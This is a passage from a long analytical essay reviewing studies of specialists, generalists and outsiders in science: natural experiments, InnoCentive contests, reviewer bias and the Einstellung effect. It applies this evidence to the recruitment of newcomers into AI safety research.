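Specialists fell 22% behind generalists in the slower subfields and moved about 43% ahead in the faster ones. Teodoridis and her co-authors report that specialists did 83% better relative to generalists in the fast subfields than in the slow ones, a figure that is easy to misread as the specialists' lead. Plain counts of papers and counts of papers in the top 5% by citations show the same pattern, with smaller gaps.

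Most of the reversal came from the generalists' decline. Specialists in the fast subfields did about 16% better than specialists in the slow ones, but generalists did 37% worse. Generalists had more new material to use than before, but other people could use it faster. Their number of co-authors also fell by 31% relative to generalists in slow subfields, while the number for specialists rose by 18%. Some of the specialists' advantage may therefore have come from being in demand as co-authors.

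Soviet mathematicians also emigrated after the collapse, and competition for jobs might have hurt generalists more than specialists. Teodoridis and her co-authors therefore repeated the analysis for Japan, which has no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, and found the same pattern.

Nobody in this sample was a beginner, and the researchers did not follow people into new fields, so any lesson for newcomers is by analogy. Like a generalist, someone who changes fields knows more about other subjects and less about the new one. She would probably find a fast-moving field harder to keep up with, as the burden of knowledge theory predicts.

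But it matters why a field is moving fast. The Soviet results extended mathematics that specialists already knew, and that knowledge helped them see how to use the results. Quantum mechanics instead made much of older physicists' knowledge less useful. Teodoridis and her co-authors make the same distinction, and warn that specialists might have no advantage in a scientific revolution.

### The cost of changing direction

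Funders sometimes use grants to try to change what scientists study. The NIH, for example, sets aside money for research on a particular disease, population or method. According to LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), funders had long assumed that scientists would adjust their research to win such grants, without knowing whether they did or how much it cost.

Using scientists' responses to these targeted grants, Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that persuading a scientist to work on even slightly different topics took a substantial amount of money. According to the abstract of his earlier working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's topic by one standard deviation required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers describes one standard deviation as a small difference. These figures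 imply an increase from roughly $330,000 to $1.3 million a year.

*Nudging science in new directions*, from the American Economic Association, reports that scientists responded much more to funding calls that were close to their existing work. If a small change of topic is already expensive, a move from chemistry to linguistics would presumably cost far more. The pivot penalty gives scientists good reason to want compensation for moving.

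The NIH chose the topics of these grants, but scientists decided whether to apply, so the grants are a less clean natural experiment than a scientist's sudden death. Myers found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, and their higher productivity may have made up for the extra cost. A funder reviewing its targeted grants could therefore easily conclude that changing topic improves people's work, when in fact the grants had attracted more productive scientists.

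His estimates measure how reluctant established scientists are to move, not how good their work is afterwards. They also don't apply to beginners, who have no research programme to abandon. Recruiting students may be a cheaper way to expand a field quickly than persuading professors to move, even if the professors would do better work.

### Chance encounters in the library

Another natural experiment seems to show that younger scientists make better use of unexpected information. Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues (2023), in *Serendipity in Science*, studied a change in North American library cataloguing rules around 1981. Libraries had shelved some journals under the name of the organisation that published them, and the new rules moved these journals so that they were shelved by title. The *Journal of the American Medical Association*, for instance, went from A to J, so a scientist who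 went to fetch it would walk past different journals.

The researchers examined 2.4 million papers from 115 universities. After the change, scientists were somewhat more likely to cite journals they hadn't cited before, but their papers were no more disruptive on average. Papers by scientists who had drawn on a wider range of subjects became more disruptive relative to other scientists' papers. In a secondary test, papers by younger scientists also became relatively more disruptive.

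The timing of the changes makes these results hard to trust. Nahm and colleagues knew the year for only 49 of the 115 libraries, and 31 of those switched in 1981. They assumed the other 66 switched that year too. "After the change" therefore mostly means "after 1981", so anything else that affected younger and older scientists differently in the 1980s could be mistaken for an effect of the shelves. The main results did hold for the universities with known dates, but there were few of them.

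The effect of age was also tiny. Each additional year of career reduced the shift towards disruptive papers by 0.03 percentage points, so thirty years made a difference of less than one point. The effect is too small and the study design too weak to support a claim about newcomers.

### How much depends on the field

In the two strongest studies, people's backgrounds stayed the same while their fields changed. The scientists who entered a subfield after its star researcher died had much the same training a year earlier, when they were staying out of it. A mathematician who had spent the 1980s on a single subfield was equally specialised before and after the Soviet collapse, but the value of that expertise depended on how many new results arrived. Barriers to entry and the pace of a field therefore seem to matter as much as the traits of newcomers, although the researchers did not measure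 field conditions and personal traits on a common scale.

Comparisons of beginners with senior researchers across all of science mostly average over differences in how easily newcomers can enter a field. If newcomers find it easier to enter fields with no dominant figure, and papers in those fields tend to be more disruptive for other reasons, newcomers will look more disruptive than they are. Comparing papers within broad disciplines doesn't remove this bias, because the barriers that Azoulay and his co-authors found were in subfields of a few dozen papers.

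The additional papers published after the stars' deaths were unusually good, which suggests that deference had been keeping strong work out. If it had discouraged everyone except those with the best ideas, removing it would probably have let in weaker work. However, these entrants were mostly experienced scientists who could judge which problems were worth taking up, and making entry easier for beginners might bring in a very different mix of work.

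Azoulay and his co-authors decline to draw policy conclusions from their findings. They point out that a leader's control may help a new field, because it gives people shared methods and assumptions to build on. The chance to lead a field may also help persuade someone to take the risk of starting one.

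## Open contests and laboratory experiments

The prospect of challenging an eminent scientist seems to keep good researchers out of her subfield. A contest can remove that obstacle by letting anyone enter and hiding the entrants' names from the judges. Contests also record who entered and lost, information that is missing from lists of famous outsiders.

### Problems that firms could not solve

The best-known evidence comes from *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009), which studied InnoCentive, a website that began in 2001 as an offshoot of the drug company Eli Lilly. A firm posts a two- or three-page description of a technical problem, states what a solution must achieve and offers a prize. The firm and the entrants don't know each other's identities, and entrants don't know how many rivals they have.

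Jeppesen and Lakhani examined 166 problems from 26 firms, with an average prize of about $30,000. In most cases the firm's own scientists had already tried and failed, sometimes for years. Firms accepted solutions to 49 of the problems. The number of people fell steeply at each stage:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Registered with InnoCentive | Up to 80,000 |
| Opened the full description of at least one problem | 14,659 |
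| Submitted a solution | 993 |
| Won a prize | 59 |

Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed the 993 people who had submitted an entry and got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. They measured technical distance by asking respondents to rate the problem on a scale from 1 (inside their field of expertise) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). The average answer was 2.9, so respondents on average saw the problem as in or near their own field.

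People further from their field were more likely to win. Each extra point on the scale raised the chance of winning by 3.3% (apparently percentage points). This figure is hard to interpret because the statistical model corrects for who chose to enter, so it describes what would happen if everyone who opened a problem had submitted a solution. The published coefficients imply that someone with average characteristics would then win about 58% of the time, which is hard to believe when only 12% of the surveyed entrants won.

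I trust the direction of this result more than its size, but even the direction is uncertain. The simple correlation between distance and winning was only 0.09, and the estimate was no longer statistically significant when Jeppesen and Lakhani excluded entrants who had worked in teams. Winners also rated their distance from the problem after learning they had won, which may have influenced their answers.

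Jeppesen and Lakhani used gender as a measure of social distance, reasoning that science has often kept women out of its inner circles. They estimated that being a woman raised the chance of winning by 23.4%, which has the same problem of interpretation. In the survey, 7 of 32 women had won, compared with 32 of 288 men. But winners were much more likely than losers to respond, and the gap is smaller among all 993 entrants, of whom 9 of the 113 women (8.0%) and 50 of the 880 men (5.7%) won. If women and men had won at the same rate, there would have been about seven female winners, roughly two fewer than there were.

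Jeppesen and Lakhani also point out that women were less likely than men to submit a solution after opening a problem. Perhaps women submitted only when they were very confident. In that case, their success would reflect how carefully they chose problems rather than any advantage of being outsiders.

### What the winners brought with them

The successful outsiders on InnoCentive were mostly not beginners. About 65% of the people surveyed had a PhD, and on average they had finished their education 16 years earlier. Nearly three-quarters of the winners said they had based their entry at least partly on existing solutions, either their own or other people's. People with fewer scientific interests were also somewhat more likely to win, so the contests seem to have rewarded specialists from other fields more than generalists.

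One firm could not work out whether an abnormality it had seen in its research was a sign of toxicity, even after consulting specialists. A protein crystallographer, who studies the structure of proteins and did not normally work on toxicology, solved the problem with methods common in her own field, much as Delbrück applied what he already knew to Luria's bacteria.

Jeppesen and Lakhani expect success to rise with a solver's distance from a problem up to a point and then fall, because a solver has to know something relevant as well as something different. The fall might not appear in their data if people who were too far from a problem never entered. Clancy, whose newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* reviews research on innovation, similarly concludes from three other papers that the most useful knowledge tends to be distinct from what a researcher already knows but close to it.

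### Why most outsiders would still fail

An entrant from a distant field can have a good chance of winning even though a typical person from that field has almost none, because people choose whether to enter. Suppose 10,000 outsiders and 100 specialists read about a problem. Only 20 outsiders recognise it as something their own methods could solve and enter, and two of them (10%) win. Forty specialists enter, and two of them (5%) win.

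Among entrants, outsiders won 10% of the time and specialists 5%. But among everyone who read the problem, only 0.02% of outsiders solved it, compared with 2% of specialists. An employer would therefore be mistaken to hire an outsider at random because outsiders win contests. On InnoCentive itself, only about 0.4% of the people who opened a problem ever won anything, and Jeppesen and Lakhani describe the odds for any one marginal entrant as extremely low.

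Outsiders also had an advantage because firms mostly posted problems that the usual approach had failed to solve. A firm has no reason to post a chemistry problem that its own chemists can solve. Outsiders' results on InnoCentive are therefore weak evidence of how they would do on the problems that specialists solve every day. Jeppesen and Lakhani add that firms may have preferred solutions that looked different from what they had already tried.

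InnoCentive also depends on having many people look at each problem. About 240 people read the average problem and ten submitted solutions. Solved problems attracted about 17 submissions, compared with seven for unsolved ones. The firm that posted a problem needed only one good answer, and it could judge answers fairly easily because it had defined the problem and set the criteria in advance. For 58% of the problems, entrants had to show that their solution worked in practice, though most survey respondents had entered contests that asked only for a written solution.

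### Asking outsiders for questions

Scientists often have to choose a question before anyone can define a good answer. In 2010, Harvard Catalyst, a centre at Harvard University that supports medical research, tried opening up the choice of question too. *Experiments in Open Innovation at Harvard Medical School* (Guinan, Boudreau and Lakhani, 2013) describes how it used InnoCentive to ask what people still needed to know to cure type 1 diabetes. According to the call, which the Harvard Gazette (2010) printed, entrants did not need expertise or a laboratory. Harvard Catalyst also invited diabetes specialists to send in unexplored ideas.

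The organisers invited more than 250,000 people, and 163 responded. Only 9% of them said they had intimate knowledge of type 1 diabetes, while about 42% were new to the subject. Nearly half had the disease or had a relative or friend with it, which means that many people new to the research already had personal experience of the illness. Respondents spent an average of 27 hours on their ideas.

The organisers had 150 proposals after removing duplicates and incomplete entries. To see whether these differed from existing research, they asked a medical librarian to label each one with PubMed's standard subject headings. They compared the proposals with random sets of 150 published articles on type 1 diabetes. The proposals shared an average of 208 headings with a set of articles, whereas two sets of articles shared 306. Each set had roughly 720 to 730 headings, so the overlap was about 29% for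 the proposals and 42% between sets of articles.

The proposals therefore differed in content from the published research, but this doesn't show that being new to the field was the reason. Specialists' untested ideas might also differ from their published articles. It would be better to compare the newcomers' proposals with those from the specialists who entered the same contest.

Harvard Catalyst had 142 members of the medical faculty score the proposals without knowing who had written them. Some reviewers worked on diabetes, some didn't but had written papers with diabetes researchers, and others had no connection to the field. Each of these three groups was split into junior and senior reviewers, making six. The groups disagreed so much that only four proposals were in the top 10% for more than one group.

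The organisers averaged all the scores and gave prizes to the top 12. The winners included a human resources professional with diabetes, a retired dentist, a geologist, an endocrinologist and several biomedical researchers. Another winner was a Harvard undergraduate in her final year (White House, 2010). This shows that people with little experience can have ideas that medical researchers rate highly. But Guinan and her co-authors don't give success rates for specialists and newcomers, so we can't tell which group did better.

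A charity then provided $1 million for Harvard faculty to turn the winning ideas into experiments, and the organisers used software to find scientists in other fields whose published work was relevant. A conventional panel of mainly diabetes experts funded seven of the 31 teams that applied. Five of the seven had a leader or co-leader with no significant history in diabetes research. These newcomers were established researchers with laboratories and long publication records, and some worked alongside experienced diabetes researchers.

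Guinan and colleagues, who designed the programme, judge it a success because it brought in new people and ideas. When Guinan and colleagues wrote their article, the seven teams were still working, so it has evidence about what reviewers thought of the ideas but not about whether the ideas were right.

### How reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas

The diabetes contest was also an experiment on reviewers. Each reviewer received 15 proposals chosen at random and scored their likely impact from 1 to 10. In Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, the organisers and a colleague used the resulting 2,130 scores to test how a reviewer's own expertise affects the verdict. They compared the subject headings of each proposal with those of the reviewer's papers, ranked all the pairs from closest to most distant, and estimated

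$$\text{score}_{ij} = \beta \times \text{distance}_{ij} + \delta_i + \eta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $i$ is the reviewer and $j$ the proposal. The term $\delta_i$ allows for some reviewers being harsher than others, and $\eta_j$ allows for some proposals being better than others. What remains, $\beta$, is the effect of distance on the score that the same proposal receives. It was 0.86, so the most distant reviewers scored a proposal almost a full point higher than the closest ones did. Because chance decided who reviewed what, this is good evidence that expertise makes reviewers more critical.

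Suppose two equally good proposals go to different reviewers, one closer to the subject than 90% of reviewers and the other closer than only 10%. The gap in distance is 0.8, so the proposal read by the closer reviewer would score about $0.8 \times 0.86 \approx 0.7$ points lower. This difference is modest compared with the standard deviation of all scores, which was 2.6, but it could still decide which proposal gets funded.

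Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs that the experts' low scores came from self-interest, such as especially harsh scores for the closest proposals, and found none. They think experts notice more flaws. When they removed personal quirks from the closest experts' scores, those experts' ranking of the best proposals moved further from everyone else's, which suggests that the experts could see differences that other reviewers missed. A specialist's poor score for a newcomer's idea may reflect prejudice, but it may also reflect a mistake that only a specialist would catch.

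Reviewers also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. Boudreau and his co-authors measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its subject-heading pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed. After adjusting for the topic, the author's record and the proposal's length and format, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel one. Nearly all the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, and a little novelty raised the score.

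The evidence for this result is weaker than for the one on distance, because nobody can assign novelty at random. About 14 reviewers scored each proposal, so the 689 scores cover roughly 50 proposals, a small number for so many adjustments. Without adjustments, the correlation between novelty and score across the contest was only -0.03. Boudreau and his co-authors acknowledge that very novel proposals may really be worse on average, since nobody knows how good any of the proposals were.

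If the penalty is real, it matters most to field-changers, whose papers tend to be more novel. Hiding names would not protect them, because the reviewers in this experiment already didn't know who had written the proposals. Bringing in reviewers from other fields would not help either, because the penalty did not detectably depend on how close the reviewer was to the subject. Adding more reviewers would reduce the role of luck, which was large. Guinan and her co-authors calculated that if three random reviewers had chosen the top 10%, the proposal ranked fifth overall would have had only a 56% chance of funding. But if reviewers share a dislike of unfamiliar ideas, a larger panel will penalize those ideas more consistently.

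### Experts who miss a better solution

Kuhn thought newcomers notice things that experienced people overlook, and psychologists have tested a version of this idea in the laboratory. They call the tendency to stick with a familiar method the Einstellung effect.

In 1942, Abraham Luchins showed that practising one method can keep people from noticing a simpler one. He asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jugs. The first five problems could all be solved by the same long method, and the next ones also had a short solution. For example, with jugs holding 23, 49 and 3 litres, people could get 20 litres by filling the second jug, then pouring off 23 litres once and 3 litres twice. They could also simply fill the first jug and pour off 3 litres. Over 80% of people missed the short method. When Luchins set a problem that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared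 with 5% of people who had not done the first five problems.

These participants had practised for only a few minutes, so a beginner can get stuck on a method soon after learning it. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) used chess to study what happens to experts.

Bilalic and McLeod (2014) describe experiments in which chess players saw positions that had both a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution was often a smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. Expert players spent an average of 37 seconds on such a position and then insisted that the smothered mate was the fastest way to win. They had missed a shorter solution, which they found easily when a change to the position ruled out the smothered mate. One player refused to believe that the shorter solution had been there all along.

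Players' eye movements help to explain this. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, found that players kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered to their first idea, even when they said and believed they were looking for alternatives.

The familiar solution reduced experts' performance to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker, but stronger players resisted the effect better. If knowledge itself caused the rigidity, the strongest players should have suffered most. It seems more likely that people get stuck when they know one good method well and few others, and that the best players know enough to find alternatives.

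The experiments also don't show newcomers beating experts. A chess beginner who has never heard of a smothered mate can't get stuck on it, but she probably won't find the better solution either. Bilalić and colleagues mention a study in which bridge players played against a computer under altered rules. Deep changes disrupted the experts more than the novices, but the experts still played better.

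Jennifer Wiley's *Expertise as mental set* (1998) comes closer to showing that knowledge can be a disadvantage. She used puzzles in which people see three words and look for a fourth that goes with all of them. Given "plate", "broken" and "shot", a baseball fan may think of "home", because of home plate, and have trouble getting to the answer, "glass". In three experiments, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse on puzzles designed to mislead them in this way.

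Bilalić and colleagues object that baseball fans are not experts in word puzzles, so Wiley's result does not show that experts are inflexible in their own field. The objection is fair, but it makes the result more relevant to people who change field, because the fans brought knowledge from one subject to a task where it did not apply, much as Kelvin did when he used physics to estimate the age of the Earth. People who change field may still be held back by habits from their old field, even if they have none from the new one.

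Laboratory puzzles leave out much of what makes research difficult. The experimenter already knows that a better answer exists, and the participants have minutes to find it, usually alone. A scientist who overlooks an alternative may come back to it months later, or hear about it from a colleague. Fixation is a drawback of experience, but these experiments don't measure how often it outweighs the benefits of experience in a scientist's career.

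### The cost of checking

In both chess problems and InnoCentive contests, people can recognise a good answer even when it comes from a stranger. A computer can confirm a checkmate, and a firm can test whether a chemical stays stable. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard researchers experiment with open innovation* describes another such contest, in which Lakhani and researchers at Harvard Medical School asked an online community of programmers for new algorithms for a problem in computational biology. Researchers can test an algorithm by running it, regardless of how much biology its author knows.

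Much research has no such test. Reviewers have to judge an argument about which problems matter, or a theory that will take ten years to check, and they accept some bad ideas and reject some good ones. Suppose outsiders submit 1,000 ideas and specialists submit 100, and each group has ten good ones. A reliable test accepts 90% of good ideas and 0.1% of bad ones, while a panel of reviewers accepts 60% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones.

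| | Accepted by a reliable test | Accepted by a panel |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' ideas | 9 good, 1 bad | 6 good, 198 bad |
| Specialists' ideas | 9 good, 0 bad | 6 good, 18 bad |

If a reliable test is available, the outsiders' ideas are as useful as the specialists', and inviting outsiders doubles the number of good ideas at little cost. When a panel judges the ideas instead, only 3% of the outsiders' accepted ideas are good, compared with 25% of the specialists'. An organiser who can fund only a few projects would then have a sound reason to prefer specialists, even though the outsiders had just as many good ideas. AI safety prizes that reward arguments rather than results anyone can test have the same problem.

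Reviewing also takes time from the people whose judgement is most valuable. The Harvard contest needed 2,130 reviews to award $30,000 in prizes. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take medical researchers 355 hours, before anyone had run an experiment.

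## The case for newcomers in AI safety, premise by premise

For several years, funders and AI companies have invited people with no background in AI safety to work on it. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme for research on how to make AI systems safe when they are much smarter than people. Applicants needed no earlier work on alignment, and OpenAI wrote that "new researchers could make enormous contributions" to a young field with many tractable problems. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team five months later, but other organisations have continued to make similar offers.

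The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched in 2025, is aimed more at people from other disciplines. Its organisers wrote that breakthroughs would require "a diversity of tools and perspectives", and they sorted their research questions by discipline so that applicants could easily find those in their own field. In its first round, the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects.

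The 2026 fellowship calls are also open to people without the usual credentials or experience. Anthropic tells applicants they don't need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience. OpenAI prioritises research ability over credentials for its new safety fellowship. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, welcomes technical researchers who are new to machine learning.

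These recruitment notices mostly make the modest claim that people without the usual credentials can do good work. The bolder claim, that newcomers are especially likely to have the field's next big ideas, comes mainly from the online forums where AI safety researchers discuss their work. The argument there runs roughly as follows:

1. AI safety has no settled paradigm.
2. There is therefore little to learn before one can contribute.
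3. The people already in the field share blind spots, because they have read the same authors and move in the same circles.
4. So newcomers will bring transformative ideas.

Some people add that outsiders founded the field, and that outsiders may therefore be the ones to remake it.

### The size of the field and how recently people joined

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations that work on AI safety and estimates the staff of each. The totals are about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and other non-technical work. A similar count in 2022 found about 300 technical and 100 non-technical. The technical workforce has grown by about 21% a year. Its largest specialisms include the safety of language models and interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model).

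These totals could easily be wrong by hundreds. They cover people at organisations known for safety work, which leaves out many university researchers and several Chinese institutes. The list has 10 technical staff at one Berkeley centre, but a member of the centre put the number at about 18. It has 25 people at a Cambridge centre, though someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's research was relevant. It also includes one organisation twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other.

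Even so, the counts show that a large share of the field arrived recently. If it grew from 400 people to 1,100 in three years, then at least 700 of the 1,100, or 64%, had joined since 2022. Part of that growth probably comes from a more thorough search for organisations, especially in governance. The growth rate for technical staff gives a lower figure. If nobody left, the share who had joined within the last three years would be

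$$1 - \frac{1}{1.21^3} \approx 44\%$$

and if a tenth of the staff left each year, it would be about 59%.

Counts of authors also suggest that many people are new or just passing through. In a collection of papers on AI safety and AI ethics, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that only 22% of authors had written more than one. The other 78% need not be new to research, since a professor of machine learning who wrote a single paper on safety would be among them. Turnover is also high in computer science generally. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) reports that new entrants made up about two-thirds of the people who posted computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv in 2025. (It seems to count anyone who first appeared after 2021.)

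The literature has grown faster than the workforce. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found that publications increased from 2016. Major machine-learning conferences accepted more than a hundred times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019, although that count relies on software to identify safety papers.

In a field as young as AI safety, comparing newcomers with established researchers may mean comparing someone in her first year with someone in her fourth. Any effect of experience on research, good or bad, would then be small and take a lot of data to detect.

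### Whether the field has a paradigm

People in AI safety often call their field pre-paradigmatic. They take the idea from Kuhn, who thought that researchers in a science without a shared theory argue over its foundations and gather facts almost at random. The description is partly right, because AI safety researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a method would keep a far more capable system safe, and they disagree about which dangers are most plausible.

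Much of their daily work nevertheless looks like normal science. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that technical organisations mostly wanted "iterators", people who can quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda. Most of these organisations expected "connectors", who create new paradigms, to become more valuable within two years as AI systems take over routine experiments. For now, someone who joins a typical safety team will probably work on a question her colleagues have already defined.

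The lack of a paradigm would also help newcomers less than it seems to. If AI safety has no paradigm, its established researchers aren't committed to one, so newcomers lack the advantage Kuhn saw in them.

This is in tension with the premise about blind spots. Both premises could be true, since researchers could share assumptions about what the danger is while disagreeing about how to deal with it. But the more assumptions they share, the closer they are to having a paradigm. At least one newcomer wrote on the forums that the field's projects looked thoroughly paradigmatic to him, because they followed the ideas of the same few writers.

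Young researchers had an advantage in quantum physics after a new theory made much of the old knowledge less useful, but AI safety has had no comparable theory.

### How much there is to learn

Two forum posts from September 2022 give very different estimates of how long it takes to learn the field. Akash (2022), in *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, claimed that people could get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in about six months to a year. johnswentworth (2022), in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, guessed that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to work that is plausibly useful. (This is the forum name of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher.)

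Both are personal impressions, and both may be roughly right, since one is about learning what other people have written and the other is about learning to tell which problems are worth working on. The burden of knowledge theory predicts that the reading takes less time in a young field. However, the literature has grown so much since 2022 that six months is probably now too optimistic. Safety researchers also rely on machine learning, a much larger and older subject.

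Employers told MATS that the hardest skill to find was research taste, the ability to spot promising directions, plan projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. People usually acquire it by working with someone who already has it, and the field has too few such people. MATS reports that a shortage of experienced supervisors limits hiring even when organisations have money.

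The shortage could be severe, by a rough calculation. If the field had 400 people in 2022, at most 400 of those working in it in 2025 had been there for three years, and many of them don't do technical research. About 2,000 research fellows are expected in 2026, which would be five for each of those 400. The headcount missed some university researchers, who would ease the shortage somewhat.

Having an experienced co-author seems to help newcomers keep publishing in computer science generally. *Behind the Paper Explosion* found that people whose first paper had an established co-author were 19.2 percentage points more likely to publish again within three years than those who started in all-newcomer teams. The reported ratio of 1.37 implies return rates of about 71% and 52%. Stronger students may find it easier to attract established co-authors, so the co-authors may not have caused the whole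 difference.

johnswentworth also thinks that relevant knowledge speeds people up. He spent about five years on neighbouring problems before he turned to alignment, and estimates that this saved him three or four years. Philosophers, in his experience, make unusually fast progress too. If he is right, newcomers do well because of what they already know, which is nearly the opposite of the idea that ignorance frees them.

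AI tools may not lower this barrier much. Employers told MATS that senior engineers use AI coding tools far more effectively than junior ones, who often accept bad code because they can't recognise it.

### Whether newcomers see what others miss

The premise that AI safety researchers share blind spots has some support. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field whose members often live, work and socialise together in a few cities and depend on a small group of donors. Critics of research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, compare it to the ape-language research of fifty years ago. They worry that researchers who expect to find scheming will read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of AI safety.

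The organisers of the Alignment Project seem to agree that the field overlooks things, since they chose research areas they thought the AI safety community underrated. But they admit that many of their alignment questions concern topics their own teams and collaborators already study. Other researchers say on the forums that the field is less uniform than it looks, because many of its leading figures accept only part of what its early writers argued, and some joined despite disliking those writers' approach.

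Suppose the blind spots are real. Whether newcomers help then depends on whether they make different mistakes. The social scientist Scott Page expresses this with an identity for a group of $n$ people who each guess a number:

$$(\bar{s} - \theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the true value, $s_i$ is one person's guess and $\bar{s}$ is the average guess. The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses.

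If the true value is 10 and three experts guess 13, 14 and 15, their average is 14 and its squared error is 16. If a newcomer who guesses 2 replaces the third expert, the average becomes 9.7 and the squared error falls to about 0.1, even though she is further from the truth than any of the experts. A newcomer who guesses 18 is just as far off as she is, but raises the squared error to 25. Researchers don't average their projects as they might average guesses, but newcomers who share the field's bias still won't correct it.

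According to johnswentworth, newcomers make very similar mistakes. He guesses that about 75% of those from machine learning start by suggesting some version of training an AI to help align AI, for example by finding flaws in another system's plans. Newcomers with a more theoretical background tend to reinvent methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour, as he once did.

His essay replied to people who wanted to fund alignment research the way investors fund start-ups, by backing nearly everyone in the hope of a few huge successes. That strategy depends on the bets being independent. If 100 newcomers each have a different idea with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If 75 of them have the same idea, there are only 26 separate bets, and the chance falls to 23%.

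The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied to johnswentworth that these ideas are not bad, but each is an entire research topic and not yet a plan for solving alignment. OpenAI's grants the following year covered several of them, including interpretability and the use of AI systems to help people evaluate other systems. The grants don't show that the newcomers were right, since OpenAI may have made the same mistake, and nobody will know until these methods have been tested on much more capable systems. Even if an idea turns out to be right, it isn't novel if most newcomers arrive with it.

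Another objection, from the statistician Radford Neal, is that the field's standard reason for rejecting an idea may be wrong, and that a newcomer is more likely to notice the flaw when she reads the argument in a paper than when a mentor tells her in person. johnswentworth answered that he gives his trainees little direct feedback because he doesn't want them to defer to him. March's simulation suggests that Neal's worry is reasonable, since the simulated group ended up knowing less when members adopted its official beliefs quickly. Training that gets newcomers up to speed may also shorten the time in which they disagree with everyone else.

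Hiring probably removes some of the remaining variety. MATS found that organisations rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, which favours newcomers who already know people in the field.

Newcomers have blind spots too. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle language, complain about trainees in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer AI models. They say the trainees pay little attention to mainstream research and tend to rediscover existing methods. Work can therefore look original to people in AI safety when researchers in a related field have known about it for years.

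### The step to transformative ideas

Even if the field has no paradigm, little to learn and many blind spots, it doesn't follow that newcomers will transform it. They also need the freedom to pursue their own ideas, and someone has to recognise the good ones. At Anthropic, mentors pitch projects to the fellows, who choose one and develop it with the mentor. This is a sensible way to train people, but it means fellows' papers mostly develop ideas that began with established researchers. When newcomers do bring their own ideas, funders have no reliable way to judge the proposals, which gives them a reason to prefer people with a track record.

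People sometimes cite the field's history to get around these difficulties. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught and has no degree, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and his writing drew many of today's researchers into the field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. People with reputations to protect had little reason to join, so it makes sense that someone without one entered the field early.

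But everyone who founds a field is new to it. The founding of AI safety therefore can't show that newcomers do better than established researchers, because the field had none to compare them with. Some of its early leaders were also academics. Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, and Stuart Russell was a leading AI researcher long before he started a safety centre at Berkeley in 2016. Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, and later changed his mind about the danger.

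Other new fields had equally mixed beginnings. John von Neumann was already among the world's leading mathematicians when he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their book on game theory in 1944. In the 1970s, a group that included a Stanford professor, Martin Hellman, and a student, Ralph Merkle, developed public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages.

### Early papers and crowded fields

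People who entered AI safety early will tend to be cited more, whatever the quality of their ideas. The physicist Mark Newman explained why in *The First-Mover Advantage in Scientific Publication* (2009). Authors often find papers through the reference lists of other papers, so work that already has citations gets more. The first papers in a field begin collecting citations when they have few competitors, and they keep their lead.

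In the model that Newman used, each new paper cites $m$ earlier papers from its field. The chance that it picks a given paper is proportional to the number of citations that paper already has, plus a constant $r$ that gives uncited papers a chance. Once the field has $n$ papers, the expected number of citations to the $i$-th is

$$r\left[\left(\frac{n}{i}\right)^{m/(m+r)} - 1\right]$$

With $m$ and $r$ both set at 10, a field of 1,000 equally good papers would look like this:

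| Order of publication | Expected citations |
|---|---|
| 10th | 90 |
| 100th | 22 |
| 500th | 4 |
| 900th | 0.5 |

Newman compared the model's predictions with data from several fields and in some of them found an advantage about as large as predicted.

Most people who wrote early AI safety papers were newcomers, so a list of the field's most cited work would make newcomers look remarkably good. But this advantage comes from being early, and someone who joins in 2026 gets it only if she starts a topic that later becomes popular. The hit rate would have the same problem, because databases usually place safety papers in a broad category such as artificial intelligence, where an early safety paper is compared with papers from the same year on topics that never became popular.

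Newman suggested looking instead for papers with far more citations than others published in the same field at about the same time. In 2014 he checked fifty papers he had picked this way five years earlier. They had since received about fifteen times as many new citations as papers that started with the same citation count. His method would be a fairer way to look for exceptional work by recent entrants to AI safety.

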